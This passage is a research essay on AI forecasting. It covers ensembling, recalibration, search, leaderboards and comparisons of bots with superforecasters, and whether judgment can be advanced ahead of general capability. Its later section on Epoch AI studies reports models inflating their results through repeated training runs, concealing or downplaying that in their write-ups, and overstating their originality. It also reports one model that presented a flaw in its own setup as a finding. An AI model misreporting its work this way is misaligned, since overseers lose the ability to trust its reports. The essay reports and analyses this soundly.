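where the pᵢ are the individual forecasts and p̄ is their average. The left side is the average individual Brier score, and the first term on the right is the score of the averaged forecast. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. Suppose a model answers the same question three times with 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. The three forecasts have an average score of 0.097, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.090.

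In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other methods contribute to a full scaffold. They work at a research group within the investment firm Bridgewater. Their system runs ten copies of a model, OpenAI's o3 by default, and each searches for news and makes its own forecast. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for facts that might settle them. The system then applies a statistical correction to the final probability. The table shows Brier scores for different versions of the system on 498 ForecastBench questions.

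| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three searches, with no follow-up | 0.1174 |
| One forecast, with searches the model chooses | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Average of ten such forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, with statistical correction | 0.1076 |
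| Complete system | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten forecasts improved the score by 0.004 to 0.006, depending on which single-forecast score is used as the baseline. By the formula above, this gain equals the variance of the ten forecasts, so individual forecasts typically differed from the average by 6 to 8 percentage points. The model's answer to a question depends noticeably on chance, and averaging removes part of this noise, much as training and teamwork did in people.

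If the forecasts are independent and have variance V, averaging n of them improves the expected score by V(1 − 1/n). Five forecasts therefore provide 80% of the possible gain and ten provide 90%. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern, with sharp improvement up to five forecasts and little more up to fifteen.

#### Combining different models

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't remove a mistake it makes every time, as the untrained Qwen3-32B showed. Models from different companies make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts can cancel errors that repetition can't, but adding more forecasters helps only if they are good enough.

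Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus scores each question in such a comparison as

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, which means that they typically gave the true outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, or about 11% less probability. If the professionals gave the true outcome 70%, that would correspond to 62% for the bots. (Whether AI has matched the best human forecasters is a separate question.)

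The spring tournament had a similar pattern. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores then fell as teams grew, levelling off at around 50 bots. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. A few wild answers have little effect on a median, but a large number of weak ones can shift it. Metaculus chose the members by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so lucky guesses on the questions used for the comparison do not explain the small teams' advantage.

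#### Supervisors and personas

Members of human forecasting teams share news and argue as well as averaging their forecasts. A supervisor model imitates this, but Alur and colleagues found that discussion without new evidence made the forecasts worse. A model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168 (lower is better), compared with 0.1140 for a simple average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor that could search scored 0.1125. It replaced the average only when it was highly confident in its revision.

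The supervisor's small lead over the average could be due to chance. It is 0.0015, slightly less than the gap between the two figures for a single forecast, which differ only randomly. The complete system, which includes a supervisor, also scored no better than a corrected average of the ten forecasts, so the supervisor may add little once the probabilities are corrected.

How a scaffold divides its work may matter more when the budget is limited. *Allocation, Not Volume* (Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues) tested three arrangements of the small model gpt-5.4-mini on 228 questions. One had a critic review a forecast, one combined several forecasts, and one had a coordinator decide how much work each question needed. The coordinator gave the best accuracy for the money.

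An easier way to imitate a team is to have one model play several characters, such as an economist and a sceptic. Metaculus tried this with one bot in early 2025 and in an experiment on 30 questions, and found little or no improvement. One of the prize winners in autumn 2025 also said that using several personas was a mistake. These tests are small, but the result is plausible because every character has the same knowledge and most of the same blind spots.

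### Recalibration

A statistician can correct an AI system's finished forecasts in the same spirit as Carla's. The usual method is Platt scaling:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and the statistician chooses a and b. When b is zero, every forecast moves away from 50% if a is greater than 1 and towards 50% if a is less than 1.

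Alur and colleagues use a = √3, a value from earlier theoretical work, and b = 0. For a forecast of 70%, the correction works as follows:

1. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85.
2. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.47.
3. The new odds are e^1.47 = 4.34, so the new probability is 4.34 / 5.34 = 81%.

If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.035. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction therefore helps on average only if events the system rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

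They evidently did on ForecastBench, because the correction improved the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That gain is larger than averaging achieved in most comparisons, and the correction takes almost no computation. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, more than twice the gain on ForecastBench, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

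Alur and colleagues suspect that models hedge because of training on human feedback. For example, a model may forecast 95% for an outcome that is already certain, to allow for unexpected events. But the same correction also improved the median forecast of human superforecasters, for whom the best value of a was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Combining forecasts may cause some of this underconfidence. If several forecasters each have different evidence that an event is likely, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has, yet an average or median is never more extreme than the most extreme individual forecast.

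The right correction depends on the system. Several of the models in the training experiments were overconfident, and making their forecasts more extreme would have made them less accurate. If events rated at 70% really happen 60% of the time, raising the forecast to 81% adds 0.035 to the expected Brier score. When Alur and colleagues estimated a and b from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and the improvement was only a little over half of what the fixed value gave. A developer who changes the model or the type of question therefore needs to check the correction again.

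Recalibration is the clearest case of improving judgment without changing other abilities, but the possible improvement is small. The correction with b = 0 never moves a forecast across 50% or changes which of two events looks more likely.

### Search adds information as well as judgment

Much of the improvement from scaffolds comes from search. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets in August 2025 and scored its forecasts on the 64 that closed within days. Its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The model's training data had ended more than a year earlier, so without search it relied on outdated information and was confidently wrong.

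Most of this gain comes from added information rather than better judgment. Choosing what to look up does take some judgment, though, and the ForecastBench results roughly separate the two effects. Search improved the score by 0.0090 in total. Of that, 0.0056 came from giving the model the results of three searches, and 0.0034 came from letting it choose further searches based on what it had found. Even the second part may reflect general research skill, which is useful for much more than forecasting.

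Search can also leak the answers when the test questions are about past events. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every result their automated check flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The problem was much worse with gpt-oss-120b. It seemed to beat all the other models on a set of prediction-market questions, but leaks affected 57% of the questions.

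### What successful bot makers do

After each tournament, Metaculus asks bot makers how their bots work and compares the answers with their scores. In autumn 2025, prize winners who had their bots explicitly work out base rates tended to score higher than other winners. Of the top 15, 40% used this practice, compared with 7% of the bottom half. This seemed to match the human experiments, where using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to accuracy.

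The next survey did not bear it out. In the table, a positive correlation means that bots with the feature scored higher.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out base rates explicitly | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| Capping very high and very low forecasts | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Using more sources of research | +0.42 | +0.19 |

The two surveys are not perfectly comparable, because the first two autumn figures cover only prize winners. But small samples alone could explain the change. Metaculus had answers from only 29 winners in autumn, so a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.65. In spring, Metaculus tested 33 features on about 40 bots. Four features were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

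In spring, bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30. This too could be chance, but it fits the point that the same correction doesn't suit every system.

Looking up similar questions or prediction markets held up better than the other practices. About a third of the autumn winners did it, while none of the other respondents did, and in spring its correlation with the score was +0.34. This is sensible in a tournament, but a bot that copies a market's price relies on the traders' judgment. It would have less of that judgment to use on questions nobody else had considered, which is where a government would most need its advice.

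### Is a scaffold worth nine months of progress?

In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, on the same logarithmic scale as the comparison with professionals. With simple scaffolds, the best available models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improves forecasts by as much as about 6 to 12 months of model progress. Metaculus's own estimate is around nine months.

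A scaffold that moved forecasting ahead by nine months and left everything else unchanged would be a clear selective gain, but the nine-month estimate is rough. It uses the five best bots out of more than a hundred, and tournament winners are partly lucky, so an equally careful scaffold would usually gain less. The gain would be larger if measured against a model that answers once from memory, because the simple bots used as the baseline already search for news and combine five forecasts. The estimate also does not separate better information from better judgment.

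Some evidence suggests that scaffolds have become more valuable as models have improved. In the first quarter of 2025, the best bot was a house bot that used OpenAI's o1 and the template Metaculus gave to every competitor. The best house bot came 2nd out of 96 in the following quarter, 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus infers that models are now better at using elaborate scaffolds.

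Competitors' choice of models explains part of the change more simply. Most competitors in early 2025 used cheaper models than o1, while 34 of the 39 who answered the autumn survey used one of the best models available. Once everyone has a good model, differences between scaffolds account for more of the ranking. But if stronger models do benefit more from a scaffold, the improvement in judgment still depends on raw capability, even though the scaffold does not increase that capability.

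### Would a forecasting scaffold help with other tasks?

Some parts of a scaffold are much more specific to forecasting than others. Platt scaling adjusts a reported probability, so it doesn't help with tasks like writing a program. Averaging probabilities is nearly as specific, since computer programs can't be averaged. A scaffold can instead generate ten programs and keep one that passes a set of tests. Aboutorabi and colleagues point out that forecasting has no such test, because the outcome is still unknown. This may be why having a model pick the best of ten forecasts worked so badly.

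Search, follow-up questions and a supervisor that checks disputed facts are much more general. With small changes, the same software could write a market report, review the literature on a disease, or perhaps help plan an attack. These parts also account for a large share of the improvement. On ForecastBench, search provided 0.0090 of the 0.0154 points separating the version without search from the complete system.

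Extra thinking time is the most general method. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of house bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The bot that reasoned more won in every pair. With GPT-5.1, it scored 11.3 points and the other bot scored 4.6, a gap that by Metaculus's arithmetic would equal about seven months of progress. But developers also use longer reasoning to improve results in mathematics and coding, so this is a gain in capability that includes forecasting.

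Neither Metaculus nor Alur and colleagues measured how their scaffolds affect other kinds of work. A fair test would have to compare a forecasting scaffold with scaffolds built for the work being tested, since companies already build them for coding. A forecasting scaffold that makes a bare model somewhat better at programming adds no danger if a better coding scaffold is already available.

The benefits of a scaffold are also easier to restrict to forecasting than those of training. A model trained to research better uses that skill in every task, and its developer can't easily remove it. With a scaffold, the operator of a forecasting service can keep the search tools and supervisor on its own servers, accept only questions about future events and return only probabilities with reasons. Customers would get better forecasts but not a more capable agent, although anyone with access to the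 underlying model could build a similar scaffold for another purpose.

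## Comparisons across models: does forecasting skill follow general capability?

Companies have released hundreds of models that differ in both forecasting skill and general capability, and comparing them is another way to find out whether the two are separate. Good judgment may be a by-product of raw capability if models' forecasts have improved in step with their coding and mathematics. But if some models forecast much better than others that are equally capable, judgment can at least vary independently of capability.

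### What correlations can show

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so almost any two abilities will be correlated across models of different ages, even if neither depends on the other. It is fairer to compare models released at about the same time. The standard formula for removing the effect of release date is

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

where a is the correlation between forecasting and capability, b is the correlation between forecasting and release date, and c is the correlation between capability and release date. Suppose b and c are both 0.9 and a is 0.85. The partial correlation is then (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.21. Forecasting would seem to follow capability closely across all models, but among models of the same age the two would be only loosely related.

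Newer models also forecast better because they were trained on more recent news, which has little to do with ability. A synthesis of Metaculus's research, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), cites a test called Daily Oracle, in which models' performance fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions as their training data aged. Letting the models look up articles reduced the decline but did not remove it.

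Even a strong correlation among models of the same age would not show that selective training is impossible, because developers built those models mainly for other purposes. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on past events, which made it a better forecaster than Qwen3-235B, but one such model on a leaderboard of 65 would hardly change the overall correlation.

Outliers are easy to misread because a model may do unusually well through luck, recent training data, or a prompt that happens to suit it.

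In 2024, *Safetywashing* found that calibration was only weakly correlated with general capability. The forecasting leaderboards are more recent and measure overall accuracy, but their published trends use release date as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI republishes one leaderboard's scores on the same website as its capabilities index, so a researcher could compare the two after removing any forecasting test from the index.

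### Trends on two leaderboards

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives models 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. Nobody knows the answers when the models forecast, so the answers can't be in the training data.

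Different models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives these adjusted scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5 (released February 2025) | 0.101 |
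| Superforecasters | 0.081 |

The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By October 2025, the median forecast from a group of members of the public had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters ranked higher.

GPT-4.5 ranked first on market questions, ahead of several newer models, mostly because it copied market prices rather than because it had unusually good judgment. The prompt included the market's current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On a separate leaderboard, where models receive no price or other help, scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the leaderboard where models could copy.

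Metaculus's FutureEval also shows forecasting improving with newer models. In its first four tournaments, from 2024 to mid-2025, the choice of model affected results more than anything else a bot maker did, and simple bots with the best models finished in the top five. Model choice still seemed to matter in spring 2026, when the ten most successful competitors who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 was the best single predictor of a bot's score, although the relationship was not statistically significant.

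Newer models don't reliably forecast better, though. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares 65 house bots, most of which differed only in their model. OpenAI's o3, which had come second in the whole tournament a year earlier, still ranked fourth among them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, while neither version of Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same company, was in the top twelve.

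Chance could explain most of these exceptions. GPT-5.1 beat the newer GPT-5.2 by 11.3 points to 8.6 when both reasoned at length, but lost 4.6 to 6.5 when both used their standard settings. If GPT-5.1 had better judgment, it should probably have won both times. The margins of error were around three or four points either way, so a tournament of 297 questions can separate good models from poor ones but can't reliably rank models that are close in ability.

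The leaderboards therefore support the view that general progress improves forecasting. No model on them has yet shown judgment that clearly differs from what its capability would suggest. This is weak evidence against the possibility of such a model, since the results are so noisy that differences of the size one might expect would be hard to see.

### How AI compares with the best people

General progress in AI has likely already brought some systems level with skilled human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named several systems, including some from xAI and Google DeepMind, whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, is a scaffold that searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has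 another model produce the final answer.

The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems equal superforecasters, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking. These questions involve looking up figures and working out base rates, tasks that suit a computer.

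Since 2024, Metaculus has compared the best bots in its tournaments with a team of professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
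| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which implies the approximate interval in the last row. The professionals' lead was tiny, but the summer test was less precise than the spring one. Its result is compatible with either side leading by about six points, which means assigning roughly 6% more probability to what actually happened.

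The bots made no visible progress against the professionals during the first year, although the models behind them were improving. That could be a sign that forecasting skill does not always follow general capability. But the intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have stayed at about 15 points or narrowed slowly. The professionals may also have improved, since they can use AI themselves.

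The best individual people are still ahead of the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. Metaculus found that the spring bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but there were too few questions of each type to rely on this. The professionals did better on 64% of questions overall, but the overall result was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

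Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In August a bot was leading the summer Cup, and AI held five of the top ten places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks it is close. He discloses in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he works with Preseen.

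A high rank among all entrants can be misleading, because many people answer only a few questions. A simple Metaculus bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

#### An old human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention.

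The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024 and never updated them. The AI systems have kept improving since then, and people might have improved as well. The two groups answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. On market questions, the institute compares each group with the market's accuracy on the questions that group answered. This favors the superforecasters if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and the newer AI systems if markets have become less accurate.

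Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support this objection, since teams did better than individuals. However, the human score is the median of many people's forecasts, so it reduces some of the noise in individual forecasts, as a team would.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round of the same kind would not fix the underlying problems.

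Metaculus's tournaments answer these objections better. The professionals make new forecasts every season, have three days for each question, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date, and said the professionals had won every time "by a large margin". Metaculus had not yet published its analysis of the spring tournament, which showed that the margin had almost disappeared. Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the tournaments' questions are all short-term. Neither the tournaments nor ForecastBench can show how well AI would do on the unusual, long-range questions that governments most need help with.

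#### A price to copy

GPT-4.5 had done well on market questions by copying prices, and Good Judgment asked whether the newer systems were doing the same. It cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%.

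That example is weaker evidence than it seems. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens, and the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year. A forecaster could be slightly overconfident and still look better than the market for a long time.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth on ForecastBench as a whole. For each market question, the institute subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Anyone who submits the market's price on the day that forecasts are due therefore scores exactly zero, and a forecaster with a negative score has beaten the market. The institute then converts the average, A, to a scale on which higher is better:

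index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.077 in August 2026. A copier who submits the due-date price has an A of zero and gets an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying it gives 70.9.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
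| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Someone who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, so the institute's test models showed almost no skill without the market price. With the price, they did slightly worse than if they had copied it exactly. These models could not search for news, which makes them much weaker than a full forecasting system. But the table shows that a typical model's score on these questions reflects the market's judgment more than its own.

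Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as using the price that forecasters were shown. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price in their prompts.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would pass an ordinary significance test on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that testing them individually is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Cassi's system can't have reached 76.6 just by copying either price. It may have started from the price and improved on it, as some of the superforecasters did. They had been shown the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed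 about right.

The copying objection is therefore a weak argument against the claim that Cassi matches the superforecasters, though Cassi's small lead over them could easily be chance. The objection matters more when comparing models, because giving every model the same market price hides differences in judgment. A poor forecaster that copies the price will beat a better one that tries to work out the answer alone. Studies of how forecasting relates to capability should use scores from models that were not shown a price.

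The index is also unreliable for measuring progress over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because C, which depends on the whole pool of questions, rose by more than a third.

### Equal capability but unequal work

Forecasting questions leave out much of what people mean by good judgment, such as deciding which results matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested some of these other skills by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the same standards they would apply to an employee.

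Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The two models also had similar general capability, scoring 164 and 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not fit this pattern. They were roughly tied on the index in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable averaged 82% on real work and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

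The 17-point gap between models of equal capability may support the weak reading of the claim that judgment is separate, but it could also be due to chance or to differences in technical skill. With only 11 tasks, as in October, one model could lead by that much by succeeding completely on two tasks that the other failed completely. Models with the same total score can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, among the previous versions, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167. If the newer versions differ in the same way, Fable may just be better at the technical skills that Epoch AI's work requires.

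The mistakes themselves are more informative about judgment. In November, the models often reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In a small experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported this as an important discovery about the models, when it was a fault in its own setup.

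A good researcher would have been suspicious of that result. This skill is close to forecasting, since it means estimating how likely a capable model is to fail to answer at all, and how likely it is that the experiment has gone wrong. Astra could write and run the experiment but apparently did not make these estimates. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involved judgment.

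The best forecasting bots perform about as well as a team of professional forecasters, while the best models still can't meet an ordinary professional standard in research work. The two comparisons use different systems and different people, and forecasting bots have scaffolds designed for the task. Still, they suggest that a system can forecast accurately without having the rest of good judgment. In forecasting, the model is given exactly what to estimate and when the answer will be known, whereas in research it has to notice for itself that a question needs asking.

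#### Poor judgment or misleading reports?

Another Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), found that models overstated their own results. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training AI models, to see whether they could match a method that people had recently published but neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

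GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 35% of the human method's improvement, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable's method did not help at all. Both models reported inflated results after repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Both models also overstated how original their methods were.

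Both models recognised in their recorded reasoning that the extra runs would inflate their scores, so the inflated results may not reflect overconfidence, the error that forecasting training corrects. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. If the models knew that their results were inflated, their judgment was better than their reports suggest.

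Researchers could test whether a model misjudges its work or misreports it by asking, before anyone checks the work, how likely its method is to beat the existing one in a fresh experiment. They could then run the experiment many times and score the forecasts. If the model's write-up reports success but its forecast is only 10%, its judgment was realistic and the write-up was misleading. If the forecast is 90% and the method fails, the model misjudged the work, and training on forecasts might help.

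## The arguments for and against advancing judgment ahead of other abilities

Even if developers can improve an AI system's judgment ahead of its other abilities, the lead might not last, and it might not make the world safer. Lukas Finnveden made a detailed case for trying in the Forethought essay of 2024 on "AI for epistemics". He separates "understanding", which covers forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. His argument has three steps:

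1. Understanding the world differs from building technology in ways that affect which methods work.
2. Methods that suit understanding may therefore advance it more than they advance building.
3. A world with more understanding relative to building is safer.

Finnveden is cautious about all three steps. He grants that every difference he lists has exceptions, says only that the differences "may lead to some opportunities", and suspects, but is not confident, that the third step is true.

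### Is understanding different from building?

Building usually provides better feedback than understanding does. A programmer can find out in seconds whether code passes its tests, while a diplomat may wait years to learn whether a treaty was wise. But a drug trial also takes years, and anyone can check a forecast about next week a week later. The forecasting example is a problem for Finnveden, because training on outcomes depends on this kind of quick, clear feedback. The part of understanding that developers can most easily train is therefore the part most like building. The difference in feedback still explains why judgment might need special effort, since companies make the fastest progress where feedback is good.

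Builders can also rely more on precise mathematics, which can predict whether a bridge will stand but not whether a coalition government will last. Mathematics helps less with AI, the technology Finnveden worries about most, because AI research involves a great deal of trial and error.

His third difference is that technology divides more neatly into specialised parts. Someone improving a battery can ignore most of the world, while someone forecasting a war has to combine scraps of military, economic and personal information. This could count against his argument, because combining evidence from many fields is close to what people mean by general intelligence, so understanding may need more general capability than building does. The experiments on people are a partial answer to this objection, since an hour of training made volunteers better at this kind of work mainly by reducing noise.

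The last difference, political bias, looks most promising for improving judgment without also improving other abilities. An analyst who learns to discount her own party loyalties will forecast elections and wars better, but the same habit would hardly help her design a battery. Myside bias is also almost unrelated to intelligence among university students. Researchers could test whether the same is true of AI models by swapping the parties' names in forecasting questions and measuring how much the forecasts change.

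Finnveden's second step doesn't follow from the first alone, because different tasks can draw on the same ability. Stronger legs, for example, help with both football and sprinting. Only experiments can show whether a method favours understanding. Besides practice at forecasting, he suggests work on "scalable oversight", which helps people check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, usually by using other AI systems. Such methods make up for missing feedback, so they should help most where feedback is poor.

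The third step depends on how much danger comes from mistakes. Finnveden personally estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This assumes that people with accurate beliefs could act on them. A commenter on a later proposal by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that plenty of people already see the danger but can't coordinate the rest of the world.

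### Will general progress swamp the work?

Finnveden himself raises the objection that specialised work on judgment may soon stop mattering. AI researchers speak of the "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve abilities that help with forecasting, such as working independently for long periods, so a small project that competes with them will probably lose.

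How serious this is depends on whether a method's benefit carries over to the next model. General progress has largely outweighed the benefit of Metaculus's optimised prompts, which did not help a model that already reasoned at length. Elaborate scaffolds have kept more of their benefit.

Finnveden therefore favours projects that use computing power to improve judgment, such as having AI systems write forecasting questions and look up the answers. In 2024 he worried that models might not be good enough to do this easily. Turtel and colleagues have since trained a model this way, as have Chandak and colleagues, whose system drafted 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and discarded 93% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of questions loses value because newer models have already been trained on the answers. The process for generating questions stays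 useful for longer, since a developer can run it again on fresh news.

His other criterion is that industry should be neglecting the work, which may no longer be true of forecasting. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast, and six of the eight researchers worked at Amazon. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), there is probably already enough interest in investing in forecasting tools. This commercial interest is good for judgment, though companies may improve their systems' coding even faster.

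The same article suggests looking for work that more AI labour can't speed up, such as collecting people's views on what a wise decision looks like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that a future system can learn from them. It also argues that the order in which abilities arrive could matter a great deal if AI starts to automate research. On that view even a short lead has value, though how much depends on whether any important decisions come up during it. For example, better advice that arrives nine months early could come in time for a decision about releasing a dangerous system.

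### Can AI judge well where data are scarce?

Wei Dai has raised the deeper difficulty that good reasoning about philosophy and long-range strategy may require models that learn as efficiently as people. AI models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and they make up for it by training on enormous amounts very quickly. They have therefore become superhuman in some areas with plentiful data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and coding, but they lag in philosophy and strategy. If good reasoning in these subjects does require more efficient learning, improving judgment would mean a large rise in general capability, because a model that can learn strategy from a few examples can probably learn virology the same way.

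The person who replied to him suggested three possibilities. Developers could make models learn more efficiently, which concedes his point. They could invest heavily in curated data and feedback on good reasoning about vague questions, though the respondent had no examples ready. They could also build scaffolds or other external systems around the model to get better reasoning from its existing abilities.

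Curating the data would require judges who can recognise good reasoning without knowing how things turned out. Superforecasters and policy analysts could do some of this, but a model trained on their approval may learn only to sound like them.

External systems are more promising, although some of their parts also depend on outcomes. A statistician can't recalibrate forecasts about the next decade, because nobody can know which way to correct them until the results are in. Averaging, however, reduces noise without any feedback. Its benefit depends only on how much the forecasts differ, which a developer can measure today by asking the model the same question ten times. It doesn't correct mistakes that the forecasts share.

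Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, thinks people exaggerate the need for feedback. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) points out that AI has improved at aspects of programming that no test fully captures, such as writing simple, maintainable code. He suggests checking a system's strategic judgment by having it play strategy games such as *Civilization V*, or predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question through. These tests are useful, but games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a model that perfectly predicts experts will repeat their mistakes.

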